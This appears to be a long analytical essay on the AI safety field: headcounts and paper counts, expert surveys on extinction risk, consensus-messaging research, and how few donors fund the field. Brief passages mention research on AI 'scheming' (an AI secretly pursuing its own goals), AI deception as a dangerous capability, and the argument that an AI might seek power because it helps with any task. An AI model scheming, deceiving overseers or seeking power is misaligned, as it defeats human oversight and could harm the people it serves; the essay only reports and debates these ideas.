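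Hanson also thought there was plenty of time. Researchers asked when human-level AI would arrive usually said 40 or 50 years. He put more trust in their answers about how far their own specialty had come in the past 20 years, because people who had struggled with one problem for that long knew how much of it remained unsolved. Extrapolating from those answers gave at least a century, perhaps several. The direct estimates were also inconsistent, since surveys about when most people would lose their jobs to machines produced dates about twice as far away.

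The estimate of a century or more now looks too long. Hanson said the extrapolation would hold only while the tools, people and incentives in AI stayed similar, and they didn't. Transformer noted in 2025 that a handful of graphics processors had been enough to train a language model less than a decade earlier. By 2025, a leading model needed more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars. When Hanson was interviewed, the impressive system was AlphaGo, which played one board game. A single model can now write software, translate and explain a legal contract. Hanson had also said that experienced AI researchers pretty uniformly agreed "We're not close." In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced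 systems.

His reasons for waiting hold up better than his dates, but they no longer support waiting. He wanted people to deal with concrete systems when those systems went wrong, and such systems now exist. His limit of 100 never applied to that work, so he could accept a field of thousands today without contradicting what he said in 2019.

Later events favor Hanson in two ways. Most of the field's growth came after capable models appeared, much as he would have predicted. The field also survived with a number of people within his range, since one person who was around in 2015 remembers at most 30 people working on catastrophic risk from AI. This survival is the best evidence for an attention threshold in the tens, but it is only one case, and a field that died out with 30 members would be much harder to find.

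The main objection to his view is that researchers take years to train. The 30 or so researchers working in 2015 helped produce the mentors of the 2020s. If everyone had waited for a worrying AI system to appear, the first large group of recruits would have had almost nobody to learn from.

### Counting the people and the papers

McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the most detailed headcount, estimates that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. The technical figure covers 67 active organizations, including companies' safety teams, university groups and nonprofits. McAleese looked at each organization's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive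 guess.

| Year | Estimate | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30 at most | People researching catastrophic AI risk, as one participant remembers it |
| 2022 | about 400 | 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents |
| 2025 | about 1,100 | 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents |

The count rose from 400 to 1,100 partly because McAleese found more organizations the second time. One reader noticed that the new analysis had also raised the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the current technical count might be 50 to 100% too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. McAleese replied that some of the increase came from the new method, which assumes every organization has always had its present staff and so overstates the early figures. It gives about 50 people for 2015, which McAleese agreed was too high.

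McAleese counts people at organizations that work on safety, so the count may miss professors who study it alongside other topics. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* instead puts the number of people focused on the most important challenges from AI at "only a few thousand."

Counting authors gives much larger numbers. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out those on safety or ethics. They found 9,634 people whose papers in that set were all about safety. Only 1,233 of them had written more than one. The rest had contributed to a single safety paper, perhaps as students or while mainly working on something else.

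*Whose Safety?* (2026) found that safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 (34 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (1,282 papers). The number of safety papers rose 38-fold but their share rose about 13-fold, because the conferences accepted about three times as many papers in total in 2025 as in 2020.

Whether safety appears to be keeping up with the rest of AI depends on whether one counts staff or papers. McAleese's fitted curve has technical safety staff growing 21% a year, while a reader estimated that the workforce making AI more capable was growing 30 to 40% a year. At those rates, dedicated safety researchers would be a shrinking share of the AI workforce even while safety papers became a growing share of the literature. Both can be true if people outside the dedicated organizations write many of the papers, as the large number of one-time authors suggests.

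All these counts also depend on what "safety" means. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, write about "existential safety," which covers only risks on the scale of human extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simple view that the field includes any project meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find that many safety researchers and organizations talk as if the field were narrower. Under the simple view, research on biased hiring software would count. *Whose Safety?* found 1,213 ethics papers in 2025, so including them would nearly double that year's total. Under the extinction definition, much of the work on making models reliable would drop out. Nobody has published a count of people whose work mainly concerns extinction that is nearly as careful as the counts of papers.

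### What growth changes

Computer scientists build careers on conference papers more than on journal articles. In 2021, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* described AI safety as a "nascent research community" with regular workshops at the large AI conferences but no independent conference. Safety research has since moved into the main programs of those conferences, where *Whose Safety?* found 97.1% of safety papers. A doctoral student can now study safety and still graduate with publications that any computer science department will recognize. That removes much of the career risk that Frickel and Gross describe, so researchers may no longer need to be deeply worried about AI to enter the field, as long as they find the subject interesting.

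Supervisors are harder to find. MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, saw applications rise about 20-fold in three years, and by 2025 its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. Persuading another thousand people to apply would now add few researchers unless the program also found more mentors. The demand for supervision also influences what people study. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients had drawn language researchers at universities into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute.

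Company jobs bring high pay and sometimes access to unreleased models, but the employer can decide what its researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched draft papers for unflattering implications. People avoided some projects because they expected this scrutiny. A headcount that includes company teams therefore counts people who may not be free to report bad news.

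Standards of evidence have lagged behind. An expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said the field was not yet mature enough to accept studies of human users as a necessary part of evaluating AI. If a model correctly answers a dangerous chemistry question, nobody knows without such a study whether an amateur could use the answer. The paper also warns against adding a few human participants for appearance's sake. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a written code requiring researchers to make their research materials public and disclose the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Older sciences enforce similar rules through journals and reviewers, which many AI safety researchers bypass.

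### Whether a small field shares its errors

Critics worry that in a field this small and sociable, everyone could make the same mistake. Transformer describes researchers, funders and company staff who work in the same few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area and are often friends, housemates or partners. It discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a large AI safety donor. One paper it quotes compares studies of "scheming," in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of 50 years ago. The critics say that an overlapping group of authors wrote most of the scheming papers, and that they belonged to a community that already expected very powerful AI soon. They might therefore interpret behavior as scheming when it has a more ordinary explanation.

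Simple statistics show why this matters for a headcount. Suppose n researchers each estimate a risk, their errors are of similar size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their estimates is then as reliable as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between researchers' errors, ρ, is 0.1, 100 researchers are equivalent to about nine independent ones. Expanding the field to 1,100 people raises that number only to about ten, while keeping 100 people and reducing ρ to 0.02 raises it to about 34. These values are only illustrative because nobody has measured ρ for AI safety, but they show that a few dozen people with different training and different friends could improve the field's judgment more than would a thousand people who learned from the same mentors.

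Co-authorship gives a rough idea of how closed the field is. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. A few people connected the two groups, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the figure to 90.7%. But ethics researchers also worked mostly with one another, in 68.2% of their collaborations, compared with 73.5% for safety researchers. Co-authorship also doesn't show whether researchers share the same mistakes. Ahmed and colleagues' observations are closer to the criticism. As *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* summarizes them, the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, risks an intellectual monoculture, and has a lot of influence on policy for its size.

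Researchers in the field mostly defend its habits by saying they save time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which in AI is "like three years in the rest of the world." Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, found it much easier to hire someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT, and most machine learning researchers now post their papers online before review anyway. On forums such as LessWrong, they can get detailed criticism within days. The field is also close-knit for an innocent reason, since for almost a decade hardly anyone else wanted to do the work.

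These are good reasons to publish quickly, but forum members who have all read the same essays can respond within hours and still miss errors that an outsider would notice. Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual venues, and reported in 2023 that a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The thousands of one-time authors may be a better safeguard against shared errors because they have less invested in the community's assumptions, but only if its core members read their papers and are willing to be persuaded by them.

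## How many experts must agree before others listen

Few legislators or newspaper editors can check an argument about how a future AI system might behave, but they can ask people who build such systems and see whether they agree with one another. This is usually sensible, because specialists who study a question separately and reach the same answer are more likely to be right than any one of them alone, and counting them is much quicker than learning the subject. Campaigners know how much expert agreement matters. *The Gateway Belief Model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019) quotes the American political strategist Frank Luntz, who warned in 2002 that people would change their views on global warming if they came to think the science was settled. He advised continuing to talk about the lack of certainty.

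### From expert agreement to public support

The gateway belief model describes how expert agreement might change public opinion. In this model, people who hear that nearly all experts agree raise their own estimate of that agreement. They then become more convinced that the problem is real and worry about it more, both of which make them more willing to support action.

*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Most read that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that humans are changing the climate, while a control group read unrelated news. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points compared with the control group.

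The effect shrank at each later step. Each extra point of perceived agreement went with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 points more belief that humans cause it, and 0.07 points more worry. Across all the paths, a 12.8-point rise in perceived agreement produces about half a point more support for action on a 100-point scale.

Kahan, in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), doubted even that. When the original paper reported changes in belief, worry and support, it had pooled the people who read about the scientists with those who read about Star Wars. Kahan separated them and found that both groups ended up about equally convinced that climate change was happening. Their support for action differed by 2.5 points, which could easily be chance. Kahan also argued that the later links in the model were only correlations and did not show that the message had caused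 anything beyond the first step. The model's creators replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that the message raised support indirectly, through belief and worry. The experiment was too small to settle this, because Kahan's figures imply a margin of error of about 4.5 points on support, nine times the effect the model predicts.

Larger studies have not fully settled whether consensus messages raise support for action. The 2019 replication by van der Linden and colleagues, with 6,301 American participants, found a direct effect on support. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) recruited 10,527 people and measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. The 97% message raised perceived agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, belief by 0.06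 to 0.10 and worry by 0.05. Support for action rose by 0.02, and the true figure could be zero. Results on vaccines are also mixed. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* reports a rise in support of 0.44 standard deviations, but the control group had only 43 people. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, a later experiment, found that ten of 12 effects on worry, belief and policy support were not statistically significant.

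Messages about expert agreement seem at least to do little harm. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found no evidence that the messages backfired among conservatives. The benefit may not last, though. Kahan cites a study in which belief in human-caused climate change rose right after the message but was no longer significantly higher six months later.

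Other messages can lower people's estimates of expert agreement. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes earlier studies in which the estimates fell after people read skeptic organizations' claims that scientists disagreed, or news reports that gave skeptics disproportionate space. Even an accurate figure may not persuade anyone unless it is close to 100%. Većkalov and colleagues also tried adding that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, but this did not increase worry or support any further, possibly because 88% wasn't high enough or because most people had already guessed about that number. AI researchers are much further from unanimity than climate scientists are on this question.

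### What AI researchers say about extinction

Experts who answered a poll in 2012 and 2013 gave about a one in three chance that developing machines as capable as people, and then more capable ones, would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). "Bad" is vague, and later surveys asked about extinction.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best known of these surveys, conducted in October 2023. The team wrote to roughly 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. One question asked how likely future progress in AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humankind. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised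 the mean to 16.2%. Other participants answered a version limited to the next 100 years, with a median of 5%, or one about losing control of AI, with a median of 10%.

The survey got no answer from 85% of the researchers, and worried people might have been more likely to take part. Katja Grace, who led the survey, addressed this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who started it finished. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of superhuman AI also had a median of 5%, so people especially interested in the subject can't have produced that figure. A larger survey that recruited similarly, published in 2025, had a response rate of 4%.

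Advocates and skeptics can both quote this survey accurately and leave opposite impressions.

| What researchers said in 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| Good outcomes from superhuman AI are more likely than bad ones | 68% |
| At least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 58% |
| At least a 10% chance | 38% |
| At least a 25% chance | about 10% |
| Society should give AI safety research a higher priority | 70% |

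Most researchers saw some risk of catastrophe, but only a small minority expected one. On the question in the table, at most one researcher in ten could have thought an extremely bad outcome more likely than not. These findings are compatible because someone who expects a good outcome can still think a 5% chance of extinction is far too high. Of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

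People often claim a consensus when surveys show less agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a worldwide halt, describes "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. Part of its evidence is that 38% of researchers, a minority, gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The 58% who gave at least 5% would support a claim that most researchers see a real risk, but "consensus" would still be too strong.

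Which majority matters depends on the proposal. A government can pay for inspections of a nuclear plant without expecting a meltdown, so if most researchers see some risk from AI, that is a good reason to fund safety research. It is a weaker reason to stop development, which would also give up benefits that most of these researchers expected. They were divided about what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, with 35% choosing slower, 38% faster and 27% the current pace.

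### What newer surveys add

The 2023 results are old for a field that changes this quickly, but researchers still rely on them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 AI models the same extinction question and compared their answers with the 2023 researchers'. The models probably learned from text that discusses such estimates, so their answers shouldn't count as new expert opinions.

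*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about a wider range of harms. It used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. For 18 of 24 types of AI risk, the average expert saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments took no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10%.

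These numbers sound worse than those from 2023, but the study defined catastrophe much more broadly, to include more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A single hurricane can cost $100 billion, so an expert could expect several such catastrophes and still consider extinction very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues mention a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

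*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more skeptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive progress. This may be because company researchers know more about unreleased systems, or because people who expect explosive progress are more likely to join AI companies.

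Opinion on how fast AI should advance may have moved further. In the November 2026 survey that Sandle reported, a majority favored slowing or stopping the most advanced AI, whereas 35% preferred slower progress in 2023. The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The statements of 2023 and 2025

Survey results reach few people outside the field. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, tried something simpler, a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. As Kestin and Soares (2026) recount in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey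 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

The sentence was short enough for newspapers to print in full, and it was news that company heads were warning about their own product. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded that the government was looking at it very carefully, and about a week later he announced an international summit on AI safety. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. The statement wasn't the only influence. When it was published, ChatGPT had been out for six months, and Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies the week before.

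The statement did not noticeably change what AI researchers themselves believed. The journal version of the survey, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, also covers 738 researchers who answered in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and whose median estimate of the chance of extinction was already 5%. The share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The change was that well-known people had now spoken publicly, under their own names, about the risk of extinction. This resembles Kuran's account of hidden opinions, although nobody has measured how many researchers had been keeping quiet.

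Rethink Priorities found that 59% of ordinary Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In a follow-up survey, 36% of those who disagreed said other problems were more important, and many of them objected to the comparison with nuclear war. Some of these people may still support rules on AI.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. More than 100,000 people eventually did,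 but most were not AI experts, so the number is better evidence of the coalition's breadth than of scientific opinion.

Skeptics could answer the 2023 statement by pointing out that experts were divided, but under the 2025 proposal, such a division would keep the prohibition in place. If 70% of experts thought superintelligence was safe to build and 30% did not, there would hardly be the broad consensus on safety needed to lift the ban. Advocates of the prohibition therefore need far fewer experts on their side, provided that governments first accept the rule.

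### Whether a few famous dissenters are enough

Hinton and Bengio shared their Turing Award with Yann LeCun, but the three disagree about AI risk, so an outsider cannot use the prize to decide whom to believe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects their estimates of the chance of catastrophe from secondary lists. Hinton gives 10 to 20%, Bengio 20% and LeCun less than 0.01%, which makes Bengio's estimate more than 2,000 times LeCun's. They may define catastrophe differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

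A few dissenters can make experts look evenly split. Van der Linden and colleagues cite evidence that even a little visible disagreement among scientists can weaken public support for environmental policy. A television debate between Bengio and LeCun represents both sides equally, whatever the rest of the field thinks. Climate scientists could reply that 97% of their colleagues agreed with them. Worried AI researchers have no such figure to cite, and the disagreement in their field is real.

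LeCun can prevent a consensus almost alone, but dissent has much less effect on someone who thinks in probabilities. A person who trusts the three prizewinners equally, and takes 15% as Hinton's estimate, gets an average of about 12%. To get below 1%, they would have to give LeCun about 94% of their trust, so his dissent alone cannot make the risk negligible to anyone who takes the other two seriously.

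Statements by famous experts seem to get a quicker response than surveys of many experts. The 2022 survey had more respondents than the 2023 statement had prominent signatories, but it did not lead any prime minister to announce a summit. This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT was released between the two. Fame probably matters most for getting officials' attention. Officials who then have to write rules will want to know whether the famous scientist's colleagues agree.

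Hearing the argument itself can also change minds. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard arguing that superhuman AI threatens human extinction. In a study of the audience, nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk after the talk, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend, and Soares co-wrote the study, but the results suggest that experts will be harder to persuade than newcomers.

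### The skeptics' case against counting experts

The best skeptical argument is that there is not yet much expertise to count. Climate scientists agree because they have measured temperatures for more than a century and tested the physics behind them, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. A researcher who is good at training today's models may be no better than anyone else at predicting what much more capable ones will do in 20 years. Averaging thousands of guesses doesn't correct a mistake they all share.

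The surveys contain evidence for this view. Researchers asked about extinction from AI of any kind gave a median of 5%, while those asked only about extinction from losing control of AI gave 10%, even though the second risk is part of the first and so cannot be more likely. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was worded. People gave much lower figures after seeing the odds of other rare events. In the 2023 survey, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

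LeCun also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make advanced AI safe by building and testing it, as they did with jet engines. The researchers surveyed in 2023 partly agreed with the first point. Of 11 traits that some leading AI system might have by 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only one the median researcher thought less likely than not. Those who worry about AI risk reply that an AI might seek power without desiring it, because power helps with almost any task.

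If expert estimates are this unreliable, the low ones are unreliable too. Progress has sometimes been much faster than forecasters expected. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade ahead of predictions. Grace defends the surveys more modestly, saying they disprove the old claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. An estimate of 5% from someone who admits to guessing is still a reason to investigate. To dismiss the risk as 0.01%, someone would need to know far more about future systems than the skeptics say anyone does.

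## How many donors decide what is funded

Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015, after many leading AI researchers had signed an open letter calling for work on keeping AI safe and beneficial. Musk agreed with them, and Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason for giving: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important."

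The institute used the money for the first call for proposals on AI risk aimed at mainstream academics, and nearly 300 teams applied. Musk's gift provided about $6 million for this round. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, added $1,186,000 so that the institute could fund every proposal its reviewers considered among the strongest. Two donors paid for 37 projects at a time when perhaps 30 people were researching catastrophic risk from AI, though some of the projects were on other subjects, such as jobs and autonomous weapons.

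### Where the money came from

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, started giving several years before Musk. By 2018 he had supported between 10 and 20 organizations and projects. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that the whole field still spent only about $9 million in 2017.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, became the largest donor. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about 39 times what everyone together spent in 2017.

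Much of the other early money came from cryptocurrency. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports that he funded $51 million of grants that year. He had pledged at least the value of 20,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether at its lowest price of the year, or $42 million. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, more than all the main AI safety funders gave in 2025. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the profits of a cryptocurrency exchange, opened in February 2022 and gave AI safety roughly $32 million by August. It closed in November, when the exchange went bankrupt.

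AI companies mostly fund safety research by employing the researchers. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that four companies spent about $32 million a year this way. It multiplied the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover other costs. It assumed that Anthropic had 164 employees, so the estimate must be far too low for 2026. Companies also support outside researchers. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest, reports that in October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years.

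### Counting donors by how much they give

A field can have a long list of donors while one of them pays for almost everything. The effective number of donors takes this into account. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of the total that each donor gives, it equals

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Ten donors who give equal amounts count as ten. If one of them gives nearly everything, the number falls close to one.

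Suppose a field has 18 donors. One gives 60% of the money, another 15% and a third 10%. The other fifteen give 1% each, which together equals the second-largest donor's share. The squared shares add up to 0.36 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0015, or 0.394, and dividing 1 by that sum gives about 2.5 effective donors.

Manifund, which also makes grants itself, has collected enough figures to do this calculation for real years. Some of its figures are estimates.

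| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (mainly Tallinn until 2026) | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
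| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |
| Effective number of funders | 1.85 | 3.0 |

Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the 2025 total. The effective number of donors cannot exceed 1 divided by the square of the largest share, so the 2025 figure could not be above 1.92, even if the many donors who give through Longview, for example, were counted separately.

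Some funds also share a donor. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and was expected to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding those amounts to Coefficient's lowers the 2026 figure from 3.0 to about 2.9.

The 2026 figure also includes $250 million in planned funding from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November 1. Without its $250 million, the effective number would be 2.4. The totals cover only philanthropy, so they leave out government funding, election spending and the companies' own research.

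Growing public interest in AI has brought in few new large donors. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. At least two-thirds of the increase in funding expected in 2026 comes from funders who were already giving in 2025. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but it has removed the promise from its website, and the money seems never to have arrived.

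Small donors do not give enough to replace large ones. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that 2,171 people gave $1.5 million to Longview's public fund in 2025, an average of about $690 each. It would take about 590,000 such donors to match what Coefficient gave to AI safety that year, and Longview is closing the fund.

### Persuading a large donor

Tallinn became interested in AI risk by reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog posts on recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI could improve its own design, then use its greater ability to improve it again. In the *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat (2018)*, he described checking such arguments the way a programmer checks code, and taking them more seriously if he could not find a bug. He gave promising people a little money at first, and more if they stayed and did good work.

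Moskovitz and Tuna rely on professional advisers, who have included Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Karnofsky asked Tallinn whether Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) had produced any papers or tools likely to make AI safer. Tallinn said he knew little about its research, and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. Karnofsky was not convinced. He assumed that AI experts had good reasons for not worrying.

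In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published on the Open Philanthropy website, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once seen AI risk as a "strange preoccupation" of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. He changed his mind as he got to know experts and heard reports from the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference. Persuading this one adviser took about five years, and the organization he then led is now the field's largest donor.

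Before Open Philanthropy gave the $1,186,000 in 2015, a program officer read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser and later a co-founder of Anthropic. Staff interviewed applicants and AI researchers and attended the final review meeting. They published their reasons and their doubts, the biggest of which was that the research might turn out to be useless.

A convinced donor can convince others. Tallinn noticed that some people took an argument more seriously once he had attached his reputation to it. The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a center on existential risk with Tallinn at Cambridge, had already heard the arguments many times. Price wrote that he began to take them seriously because someone with a practical reputation in software did.

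Coefficient now decides much faster. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigates it. Coefficient first spoke with the prizewinning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days before approving $10 million to help him set up an institute. It also gave $160 million to Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. That is more than a quarter of the total that the funders in the table gave in 2025. An applicant may therefore need to persuade only two people to get more money than most foundations give to AI safety in a year.

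### Persuading a government

Public research funding depends on more people. A minister or agency head has to make the subject a priority, the legislature has to approve a budget, and officials have to write a call for proposals and find experts to judge them. Any of these people can delay or block the funding.

About eight years after Musk's gift, the US National Science Foundation promised $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy. The agency's own share was about $7.5 million a year, less than 1% of what it spends on computer science. A newer US program, AI Forge, involves two research agencies and a government AI center. Its current round offers universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million each.

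Governments can also spend a lot. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. This was nearly three times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year, according to the estimate in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, although the taskforce also worked on regulation and international coordination. Such funding does not depend on one family's fortune, but a new government can cut it.

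The UK AI Security Institute runs a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, with backers that include Schmidt Sciences, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher who seeks a government grant to avoid depending on private donors or AI companies may therefore still depend on them.

### The costs of having few donors

Researchers can lose their funding suddenly for reasons unrelated to their work. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, many recipients of grants from its fund had to return money they had received since August. Coefficient has no known problem of this kind, but if it had stopped giving in 2025, the philanthropic funding in the table would have fallen by 72%.

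Smaller funds can fail too. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported individuals and new projects, made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its replacement had not published any grants by November. Other funders filled part of the gap. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, has made more than 1,200 small grants, nearly all in 2026, but much of its money comes from Coefficient.

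Few donors may also mean few opinions about what is worth funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran a grant round alongside another program, Lightspeed Grants. The two used different advisers, but Tallinn was the largest donor to both, so an applicant he considered a poor choice would have had trouble with either.

Funders reply that they delegate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had 12 advisers for its main round in 2026, and about 40 other people can each approve quick grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. Coefficient has 43 grant staff on its AI teams. Delegating probably catches many mistakes about particular projects, but it is less likely to catch an assumption that the advisers share. Lightcone Commons' 15 evaluators include Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Scott Alexander, who have all been part of the same community for many years. Adding more people from that community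 improves judgment only a little, just as adding researchers who make the same errors does.

Grantees have reason to be careful about what they tell a donor. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2015 that the Future of Life Institute was both its partner and an organization asking it for money. The institute's estimate of how many excellent proposals it had received turned out too optimistic, and Open Philanthropy felt the institute had not drawn enough attention to some problems. The institute already had Musk's $10 million, but an organization with only one possible donor would have more to lose from being frank.

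Grantees can also lose funding for what they say in public. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew the rest of a grant it had recommended for a researcher, saying that his public statements were contrary to its values. Donors are entitled to do this, but other grantees will notice, and outsiders can't tell how many then keep quiet. Having several funders makes a grantee less dependent on any one of them. One research organization had five main supporters in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, so none of them could easily close it by leaving.

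Concern about AI risk came before the donors' money. Yudkowsky published his arguments before Tallinn supported him, and AI researchers signed their open letter before Musk paid for their research. Opponents of AI regulation can also say that a few rich people bought the whole debate, and that suspicion is harder to dismiss for the years after 2015, because donors have since decided which of those ideas grew into organizations with staff.

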